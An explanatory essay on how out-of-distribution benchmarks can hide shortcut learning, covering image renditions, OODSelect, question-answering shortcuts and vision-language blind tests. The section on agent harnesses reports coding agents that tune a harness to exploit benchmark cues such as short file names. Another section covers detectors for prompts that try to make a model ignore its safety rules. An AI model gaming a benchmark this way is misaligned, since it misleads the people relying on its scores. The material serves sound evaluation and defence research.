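| ImageNet-C | The held-back photographs with noise, blur, fog and other effects | Shortcut |
| FGSM | The held-back photographs with tiny changes calculated to fool the network | Shortcut |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | About equal |
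| ImageNet-R | Renditions of 200 classes | Non-shortcut |

(FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, here changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture. Most of the shortcuts correspond to texture, which largely survives in the first four sets but not in the last two. To support this explanation, they applied the masks to the test pictures and found that the frequencies that were enough to recognise photographs were less useful on sketches and renditions. Any designer with a set of masks can run this check on a new benchmark to see whether the cue is still there.

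The explanation fits ImageNet-C less well than the other sets. Fog mostly preserves fine texture, but blur removes it, so the average over all corruptions mixes images that keep the cue with images that don't. Separate averages for each corruption would be more informative.

The results for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R also show that we can learn little about one kind of cue from a single estimate for a whole dataset. Ye and colleagues estimated a larger correlation shift for ImageNet-V2 than for ImageNet-R, yet the shortcut classes kept their lead on ImageNet-V2 and lost it on ImageNet-R.

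### When the shortcut does harm

Wang and colleagues conclude that a frequency shortcut isn't harmful in itself. It helps on tests that keep the cue, and hurts when the test lacks the cue or when the shortcut has stopped the network from learning anything else about the class.

The evidence for harm through blocking is weak. It comes partly from classes such as "window screen", which ResNet18 recognised in 14 more of 50 photographs when they were filtered than when they were complete. That difference is too large to be chance, but such classes are very rare. At a threshold of 0.8, ResNet18 had three shortcut classes, and ResNet50 and ViT-B had one each. Without false positive rates, even these cases are uncertain.

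The rest of the evidence is a comparison between CCT, which had the most shortcut classes, and ResNet50.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | 80.57% | 74.81% | 57.73% |
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 74.17% | 48.85% |

CCT and ResNet50 are almost equal on ordinary photographs, but CCT is about nine points better on corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on certain frequencies helps a network as long as it also learns other features. They may be right, but the two networks have different architectures and came already trained from different sources, so any difference in design or training could account for the nine points. A better test would train several copies of one network, varying only how strongly the training encourages the shortcut.

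### Comparing the drops instead of the scores

The shortcut classes may simply be easier. If a network can recognise a class from 5% of the frequencies, the class probably looks much the same from one photograph to the next, which would help on any test. Their lead under FGSM, for instance, could just be the lead that they already had on unaltered photographs. To allow for this, a designer can compare how much each group loses between photographs and renditions. Economists call this kind of comparison *difference in differences*:

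extra drop = (shortcut classes on photographs − shortcut classes on renditions) − (other classes on photographs − other classes on renditions)

In an invented example, a model's accuracy falls from 85% on photographs to 44% on renditions for the shortcut classes, and from 65% to 40% for the others. The drop is 41 points for the shortcut classes and 25 for the others, a difference of 16 points. Accuracy on renditions alone would make the shortcuts look harmless, because it is four points higher for the shortcut classes.

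Wang and colleagues found something similar with larger masks (22% of the frequencies instead of 5%). At low thresholds, the shortcut classes did slightly better than the others on sketches and renditions. But their drop from photographs was still clearly larger, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the shortcuts don't help generalisation. The drop was greater on sketches than on ImageNet-R, perhaps because the sketches also lack colour.

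The reversal at 22% probably reflects how the classes were grouped more than it reflects shortcuts. At a threshold of 0.1, 993 of the 1,000 classes counted as shortcut classes for ResNet18, which left seven for comparison. For CCT, none were left. Pictures filtered this lightly look nearly complete, so the "shortcut" group is little more than the classes the network can recognise at all.

The comparison of drops is an improvement, but several things besides shortcuts can produce an extra drop:

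- Classes that start higher have more to lose. If both groups in the example kept exactly 60% of their score, the shortcut classes would fall from 85% to 51% and the others from 65% to 39%. The extra drop would be eight points, with no difference in the share lost. A designer should compare the shares too, or pair each shortcut class with another class that has the same score on photographs.
- The same 50 photographs per class serve to sort the classes and to measure their starting scores. A class whose photographs happen to be easy is more likely to land in the shortcut group, and its luck won't carry over to the renditions. Sorting with half of the photographs and measuring with the other half removes this bias.
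- Some classes are hard to draw. A window screen is almost nothing but texture, and a sketch of one could puzzle a person as well.

Different networks have shortcuts for different classes, so a designer can control for classes that are hard to draw by comparing networks on the same class. If one network has a shortcut for ox and another doesn't, both still see the same drawings of oxen, so the drawings can't explain why the first network's performance drops more on them. The designer should first subtract each network's average drop, since one may be worse at drawings in general. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their measurements would allow it.

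ImageNet-R may also have too few strong shortcuts to give a precise answer. ResNet18 had 22 classes with a filtered TPR above 0.5. If these are as common among ImageNet-R's 200 classes as among ImageNet's full 1,000, the test includes only four or five of them. The results for strong shortcuts would then depend on the peculiarities of those few classes.

### Accuracy on the line

A frequency search finds only cues that a frequency mask can isolate. Sorting the images requires no guess about the cue, but it needs many networks instead of one. The method is a response to a pattern that seemed to show that shortcuts hardly matter.

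Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. For each OOD test, they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its accuracy on data like the training data. The points usually fell very close to a rising straight line. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, with 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For satellite photographs from later years, with 162 models, it accounted for 98.4%. Training a network for longer, or on more pictures, moved its point along the same line.

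The line is straight only after a *probit transform* of both accuracies. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%.

A shortcut raises a network's accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on data where the shortcut's cue fails. If shortcuts were common and harmful, the networks that did best on familiar photographs should often do worst on new ones, and a line fitted to a plot of new accuracy against familiar accuracy should slope down. The line slopes up on most benchmarks, and many researchers read this as a sign that shortcuts are rare in practice.

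Miller and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that improving accuracy on familiar data reliably improves OOD accuracy, but that it was unclear whether this is the best way to do it. They also found exceptions, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, where models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

The reading has a gap even where the line is nearly perfect, because each point is an average over all the test images. In this invented example, the cue still works in 70% of the new images and points to the wrong class in the other 30%:

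| Network | Familiar images | New images, cue kept (70%) | New images, cue reversed (30%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 35% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 30% | 72% |

Networks that are more accurate on familiar images also score higher overall on new images, but they do worse on almost a third of those images.

### Searching for the images that the average hides

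Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such images. It works like this:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-back data from the same source.
2. Run all of them on the OOD test and record in a large table which network got which image right.
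3. Set aside 40% of the networks, half for tuning the method and half for the final result.
4. Choose a subset size S and give every image a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains the networks, until they minimise

   correlation between familiar accuracy and OOD accuracy + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

   where the OOD accuracy counts each image by its weight, and λ sets the penalty for straying from the chosen size.
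6. Take the resulting subset of S images and compute the correlation again, using the networks set aside for the final result.
7. Repeat with other sizes. Salaudeen and colleagues generally recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The weights are a practical compromise. Even 100 images have too many subsets for any computer to try them all, and adding images one at a time doesn't reliably find the best subset, because each image's effect depends on which others are already in it.

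The table gives two correlations for each dataset. The Pearson correlation (r) measures how well a straight line fits, and a few unusual networks can change it a lot. The rank correlation uses only the order of the networks. The last column gives the largest subset in the published results for which both correlations are −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test | Images or texts | r, full test | Largest subset with r ≤ −0.3 | r / rank correlation there | Largest subset with both ≤ −0.3 |
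|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 / −0.32 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 / −0.73 | 25,000 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 / −0.28 | 30,000 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 / +0.28 | 15,000 |
| Wildlife cameras, new place (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 / −0.54 | 1,500 |
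| Everyday photographs, new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 / −0.43 | 800 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 / +0.35 | 20 |

The X-rays are the most striking case. For a subset of 30,000 (42% of the test), both correlations are −0.99, so the networks' order is almost exactly reversed. At 55,000 the reversal is much weaker. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, but that figure comes from the end of the range where the reversal is weak.

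Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, but not for hospital 5 or the sketches, where the rank correlation in the largest subset is positive. A few unusual networks probably produced the negative r in those two subsets. In the published abstract, they claim only that the upward line ["can be"](#) an effect of averaging, which the results support.

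The sketches, which matter most for rendition tests, have almost no hidden subset. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' estimate that PACS has no correlation shift. Two quite different methods thus suggest that PACS contains few pictures in which a cue learned from the other styles indicates the wrong class.

### A subset chosen to be negative

OODSelect searches for images that give a negative correlation, so it is expected to find some. The main safeguard is testing those images on the 40% of networks that were not used to select them. If the selected images reflected only chance effects of particular training runs, the correlation should vanish in these other networks, but it mostly persists.

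A random split of the networks can still put a ResNet-50 in one group and the similar ResNet-152 in the other. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also selected images using some families of networks and tested other families on those images. The negative correlation for the X-rays weakened but remained. They suggest that different designs may learn different shortcuts, in which case a subset selected with ResNets will be less informative about transformers.

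They also compared OODSelect with three other ways of choosing images:

- Random subsets usually kept a positive correlation, often close to that of the full test.
- The images that most networks got wrong usually had a correlation near zero.
- The images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, often had a positive correlation. Ten such PACS sketches gave 0.52, compared with −0.48 for the ten that OODSelect chose.

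So images that look unfamiliar are not necessarily the ones on which a learned cue misleads the networks. In some datasets, the comparison with the hardest images is less favorable to OODSelect. For tissue images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images and +0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose, so difficulty explains the reversal there better than OODSelect does.

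#### Wrong labels look like shortcuts

Mislabelled test images can also produce a negative correlation. In a task with two labels, a network that gives the true answer 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time. A worse network, right 70% of the time, matches a wrong label 30% of the time. Better networks therefore score lower on mislabelled images, even without a shortcut.

Label errors could account for some of the slope, although Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their results for the hardest images rule this out. Mislabelled images should be among the hardest, because good networks' correct predictions on them are counted as errors, and the 7,500 hardest X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. Label errors can hardly account for all of a subset that covers 77% of the test. A radiologist could check by relabelling a few hundred selected X-rays and a few hundred others without knowing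 which were which.

#### New networks, but the same images

These checks all use the images that the method selected, so they show that other networks also fail on those images, but not that the images have anything in common. To test for a common property, a designer should divide the OOD images into two halves and run OODSelect on one half, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the selected images from the rest and use it to pick images from the other half. If the correlation is also negative on those images, the selected images share some property that a program can recognise.

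The paper's evidence that the selected images share a property is modest. Subsets of different sizes, selected separately, overlapped more than expected by chance. In the selected wildlife pictures, bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out tended to show them in daylight in the middle of the frame, as in training. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural disease (affecting the lining around the lungs) was more common in the selected subset, at 68% against 61%. With so many images, a seven-point difference can be statistically significant and still not identify the cue.

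Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision models to describe what distinguished the selected images. The descriptions for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", which seems out of place for a dataset that includes sketches of guitars and giraffes. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were inconsistent.

### What a benchmark needs to expose a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Salaudeen and three other researchers, points out that ordinary training often beats methods designed for robustness on popular OOD tests. The researchers argue that this happens because the tests don't change the shortcuts in a way that does harm, even though the tests are meant to measure that harm.

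An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that in a suitable test, the non-causal cues that predict the label in training must either reverse their correlation with the label or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. The paper also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

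A strong line is therefore a warning that a benchmark may be unable to expose shortcuts, but the warning is reliable only if the networks differ in how much they use the shortcut. If they all rely on stripes equally, the networks that are better at everything else will score higher on both tests, and the line will slope up even when every stripe indicates the wrong class.

The absence of a line is even weaker evidence. OODSelect chooses its subsets so that they have no upward line, so the missing line can't also be evidence that the images reverse a shortcut. The correlation is also very uncertain when few networks are tested. For the six networks tested on ImageNet-SCT, the correlation between average accuracy on photographs and on renditions is about 0.3, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.65 to 0.9.

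#### Noise in the training labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the slope also depends on errors in the *training* labels. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. With clean labels, the line sloped up despite this planted shortcut. They then corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. The line sloped down among networks that had memorised all of the training labels, including the wrong ones. It still sloped up, though less clearly, among networks that hadn't fully memorised them, for example because training stopped early. With coloured digits, the line sloped up at low levels of label noise and down at high levels.

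To memorise the wrong label "airport" for a photograph of a port, a network has to use some incidental detail of the photograph, because nothing relevant supports the label. Each memorised error adds a little reliance on irrelevant details, which does little harm on familiar data but can do a lot when those details change. More data may not help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data.

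This weakens the original inference, because the line can slope upward even when the data contain a shortcut, and a downward slope may depend on how thoroughly the networks memorised wrong labels. Anyone who reports a slope should also report the networks' accuracy on their training data and an estimate of how many training labels are wrong.

#### From a subset to a cue

OODSelect takes too much computation for most designers to run on a new benchmark. The correlation for the full set of tissue images took about 610 networks to stabilize, and the selection used thousands of networks for some datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets, so testing another network on those benchmarks takes almost no computation. The subsets suit networks trained on the same data as the originals. Models such as CLIP, which were trained on other data, showed positive correlations on the subsets,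 but the researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness.

A designer can also use a published subset to choose which cue to test next. The designer mixes, for example, 200 images from the subset with 200 others and asks annotators, who don't know which are which, to mark whether each one shows the suspected cue. For the wildlife cameras, the cue might be daylight. If 30% of the subset's pictures and 75% of the others show an animal in daylight, daylight is a good candidate. But darkness also hides the animal's markings, so the designer still needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the lighting.

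## The same problem in tests of language and vision-language models

Language models can also score well on tests by using shortcuts, and the cues are often easier to count in text than in images. A program can quickly check whether an answer shares a word with its question, whereas a person has to look at every painting of a zebra to check for stripes. Researchers have therefore been able to check language tests in ways that would be laborious with pictures.

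### Comparing two rankings of the same models

Štefánik and colleagues found that some OOD tests are worse guides to shortcuts than an ordinary test. They compared ten models that answer questions by copying words from a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset, and measured how much the models relied on five known shortcuts. A model may choose an answer because it is near the question's words in the passage, contains some of those words, shares a rare word with the question, is the first name of the right type in the passage (such as the first person named, for a "who" question), or has a certain length.

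For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and measured how much accuracy fell between the groups. They then ranked the models by this reliance and by accuracy on each of five OOD sets, and compared the rankings using *Kendall's τ*:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

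Ten models form 45 pairs. The table's third column is calculated from τ. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model on each dataset and measured its average accuracy loss on SQuAD questions where a shortcut fails.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order | Loss after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | About 41 | 15.3% |
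| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | About 40 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | About 39 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (not OOD) | 0.70 | About 38 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | About 28 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | About 25 | 3.2% |

(The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA in another table.)

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are poor guides, since a random ranking would agree on 22 or 23 pairs. The other three OOD sets agree on only one to three more pairs than SQuAD does, which is too few to conclude that they are better. Some agreement would be likely even if a test set detected no shortcuts, because a model that answers almost everything correctly can lose only a little accuracy when a shortcut fails.

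The average also hides the results for the most damaging shortcut, answer length. Models lost 10% to 17% of their accuracy when the answer didn't have the expected length, and less than 4% for three of the other four shortcuts. No dataset ranked the models well by their reliance on answer length. The highest τ was 0.29, and the τ for NaturalQuestions was −0.47.

A high τ doesn't guarantee a good choice of model either. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but it lost 4.65% on average, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. ELECTRA-Large ranked first on SearchQA, despite SearchQA's poor agreement overall.

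The last column suggests that models trained on the OOD sets learn many of the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA, one of the two worst datasets for training, has the highest τ as a test, so a dataset can be useful for ranking models even if models trained on it learn shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. They suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rank models poorly because their passages have unusual formatting, such as markers between sections, and the scores mostly reflect how well a model handles it. Scores on sketches could have the same problem.

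### Holding out a whole dataset

Sometimes the shortcut is the dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested linear classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to flag malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Fomin combined 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both. In the eleven unmixed datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also reveals the label.

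Each prompt's source dataset is easy to identify. A second classifier, trained to do this, was right 89.1% of the time using the same kind of activations, and 96.6% of the time using features that a *sparse autoencoder* (a network that separates activations into more interpretable parts) had extracted from them. Always guessing the largest dataset would give about 14% accuracy.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each dataset. The table gives the AUC for telling malicious prompts from harmless ones.

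| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Going by the first column, the four would seem equally good and nearly perfect. A separate test set doesn't help if it comes from the same sources. For Llama, the AUC on such a set was 0.997. Six of the datasets have official test sets of this kind, and accuracy on them was 1 to 25 points higher than when the classifier had not trained on that dataset.

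The largest of these gaps, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, where knowing the source doesn't reveal the label. Unmixed datasets therefore can't be the whole explanation. A classifier may learn other regularities that hold only within one dataset, or the held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that is rare in the others, so the classifier lacked relevant examples.

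To look for features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin checked how much of each feature's weight in the classifier survives when a dataset is left out:

retention = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

For Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention of at most one half. But deleting these 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, as can happen with frequencies in images. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the activation directions that best identify the datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry some information about whether a prompt is malicious.

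Holding out a dataset is therefore a good way to measure how much an ordinary test overstates accuracy on new sources, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Balancing the cues

If a cue appears in every part of a benchmark, it will also appear in any examples held out from that benchmark. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *agent harnesses*, the prompts, search rules and other software that let a language model use tools to carry out a task. Developers now use coding agents to rewrite a harness repeatedly until it scores better on a benchmark. If the documents needed for the answers tend to have short file names, the coding agent may add a rule to open files with short names first, which will also work on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

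Zhu and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, in which they control these cues. Each of its 320 tasks is an arithmetic question about twelve financial documents, of which two contain the necessary amounts and ten are distractors. Five features can give away the needed documents:

- the length and style of the file name
- the depth of the folder
- the position in the search results
- whether the relevant records are in the first half of the file
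- the format, such as a table or comma-separated values

In the *released version*, seven eighths of the needed documents have the favourable form of each feature (such as a short name), compared with half of the distractors. A document with a short name is needed in 56 of 216 cases (26%), and one with a long name in 8 of 168 (5%). In the *balanced version*, half of the needed documents and half of the distractors have each form, so a document has a one in six chance of being needed whichever form it has. The balancing also covers every combination of the five features, so a harness can't benefit from favouring, for example, short names in shallow folders.

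Five *neutralising changes* each set one feature to its balanced state and leave the other four alone. Applying all five turns the other version into the balanced one. Five *placebo changes* alter details that shouldn't matter: line endings, the order of the metadata, spaces at the ends of lines, section labels, and the order of distractors low in the search results.

Zhu and colleagues used both kinds of change only to check the benchmark's construction. After each change, a program recalculated the answer to every task from the altered documents and confirmed that it was the same. Running agents under both kinds of change would be more informative because, as with edited pictures, the results on the placebos would show how much of a fall in accuracy is due to fragility alone.

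For that comparison, the placebo should be about as disruptive as the real change. Extra spaces at the ends of lines are much less disruptive than renaming most of the files. A better placebo for file names would give every document a new name of similar length.

The table gives accuracy on 208 tasks not used in the tuning. HarnessEvolve is an existing tuning method that checks its edits on held-out tasks. CHASE is Zhu and colleagues' method. It uses a second agent to look for changes in presentation that erase the tuned harness's gains, and later edits have to keep most of their gains under those changes.

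| Harness | Released version | Balanced version | Gain, released | Gain, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Selected on the balanced version | 83.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 5.3 | 23.1 |

HarnessEvolve looks best on the released version, but most of its gain disappears on the balanced one, and the rest is within the margin of error. Checking edits on held-out tasks did not prevent this, because those tasks had the same cues.

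The initial harness, in the first row, lost 67 points even though nobody had tuned it to the released version. The model may already have preferred short names and early search results, but the balanced version is probably also harder. One of the two needed documents appears late in the search results in every balanced task, compared with a quarter of the released ones, and the agent can make only four searches and open files six times. Subtracting the initial harness's score only partly corrects for the difference in difficulty, because that score is 82% on the released version, which leaves room for a gain of at most 18 points, and 15% on the balanced version, which leaves room for 85. CHASE's larger gain on the balanced version therefore doesn't prove that it avoids shortcuts, although its score there is clearly the highest.

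For most features, a designer could avoid this difficulty by leaving the needed documents unchanged and giving seven eighths of the distractors the favourable form as well. This wouldn't work for search position, because only a few documents can come first.

On existing benchmarks, the cues are unknown, so CHASE has to search for changes that affect performance. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, it found a change that reduced a tuned harness's gain by 9.8 points on 15 new questions. The change added a field to each search result stating an offset of ten lines, but left the text of the results the same. Because it removed no cue, the change resembles a placebo more than a neutralising change, and the loss is better evidence of fragility than of a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues say that calling such sensitivity a shortcut requires specifying which properties of the documents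 and tools will stay fixed in real use.

### Training on the test set

In tests of vision-language models, the question alone can reveal the answer. The usual check is a *blind test*, in which a model answers without the image. But a blind test detects only answers the model can already guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose also measuring what a model could learn from patterns in the test itself. They intend this as a check before a benchmark's release, not as a way to train competing models.

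The method is cross-validation without the images:

1. Divide the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four parts.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth part, and record a score for each question.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth.
5. Subtract the same model's score before training.

The difference estimates how much the questions reveal about one another's answers. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model.

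| Benchmark | Content | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Questions about objects in images, such as which is closer | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
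| MMMU | Questions that require specialist knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use questions generated from templates, which leaves strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

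A blind test can miss these patterns. On the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 before training, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from prior knowledge. A designer therefore needs to run blind tests both with and without training.

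The exact differences are uncertain. The CV-Bench difference varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs, and the MMMU difference was 5.4 rather than −0.7 when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging the probability of the right option. Knowing the answer to one question about a room can also help with others about the same room, so the researchers repeated the VSI-Bench test with all the questions about a room in the same part. The gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

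Models can pick up these patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so better vision may explain very little of the improvement.

They then used hand-written rules based on the answer patterns to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained video model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The advantage of having the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the rules removed 86% of one type of question and 2% of another, so the shorter test measures a different mixture of skills. Removing common answers can also create new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not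 repeat the cross-validation on the remaining questions.

### Which checks work for renditions

Nobody seems to have tried these checks on a rendition benchmark, so what follows is a proposal.

Cross-validation on text alone is useless for ImageNet-SCT, because the test has no questions and its ten classes are equally large, so a model without the picture can't do better than 10% accuracy. The check would work for a rendition test that gives a vision-language model different answer options for each picture. For instance, if "zebra" appears among the options only when it is correct, a text-only model will learn to choose it.

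For an ordinary image classifier, the designer can withhold part of the picture instead. A simple classifier might get only the background, only small shuffled patches, or only the picture's dimensions and average colour. Cross-validating it on the renditions would uncover accidental patterns in how they were collected. For example, all the fishing vessels might come from one website that uses wide pictures. Each picture should stay in the same part as its mirrored copies and other pictures by the same artist, just as the questions about one room stay together.

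However, a pattern introduced by accident when the renditions were collected doesn't help a network trained only on photographs, unless the photographs have the same pattern. A more informative test is to train the simple classifier on part of each training photograph and test it on the same part of each rendition. Suppose a classifier given only backgrounds scores 35% when cross-validated on the renditions, but 11% on them when trained on the photographs. The renditions' backgrounds then predict the class, but in a way that this classifier could not learn from the photographs. If it scored 30% after training on photographs, the background would be a cue that carries over from photographs to renditions.

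Brown and colleagues point out that a test on part of the input can't find cues in the part it leaves out. A classifier that gets only backgrounds can't show that stripes are a cue, so a designer needs several classifiers, each given a different part of the picture. The designer should mark the pictures these classifiers get right instead of deleting them, because the cue gap can't be measured without them and removing 54% of a class of 70 would leave only 32.

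Holding out a whole source makes sense only for models that trained on renditions. The usual procedure for PACS does something similar by holding out one style. Leaving out a website removes its borders and watermarks from the training data, but zebra pictures from nearly every source show stripes. This check would therefore miss reliance on stripes, which the horses in ImageNet-SCT are meant to expose.

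A designer who has measured each network's reliance on a known cue, for example with edited pairs of pictures, can compare rankings as Štefánik and colleagues did. The comparison requires more than a handful of networks. The six tested on ImageNet-SCT form only 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent networks in one ranking changes τ by 0.13.

Neutralising changes and placebos are the easiest to adapt. A designer can edit out the stripes, the background and the colour one at a time and then all together, as with the two cues in UrbanCars, and make a placebo edit for each. A fully balanced version is harder to make, since stripes would have to be as common among the ships and frogs as among the zebras. Zhu and colleagues were also able to use a program to confirm that every change preserved the right answer, whereas people have to judge whether an edited drawing still shows a zebra.
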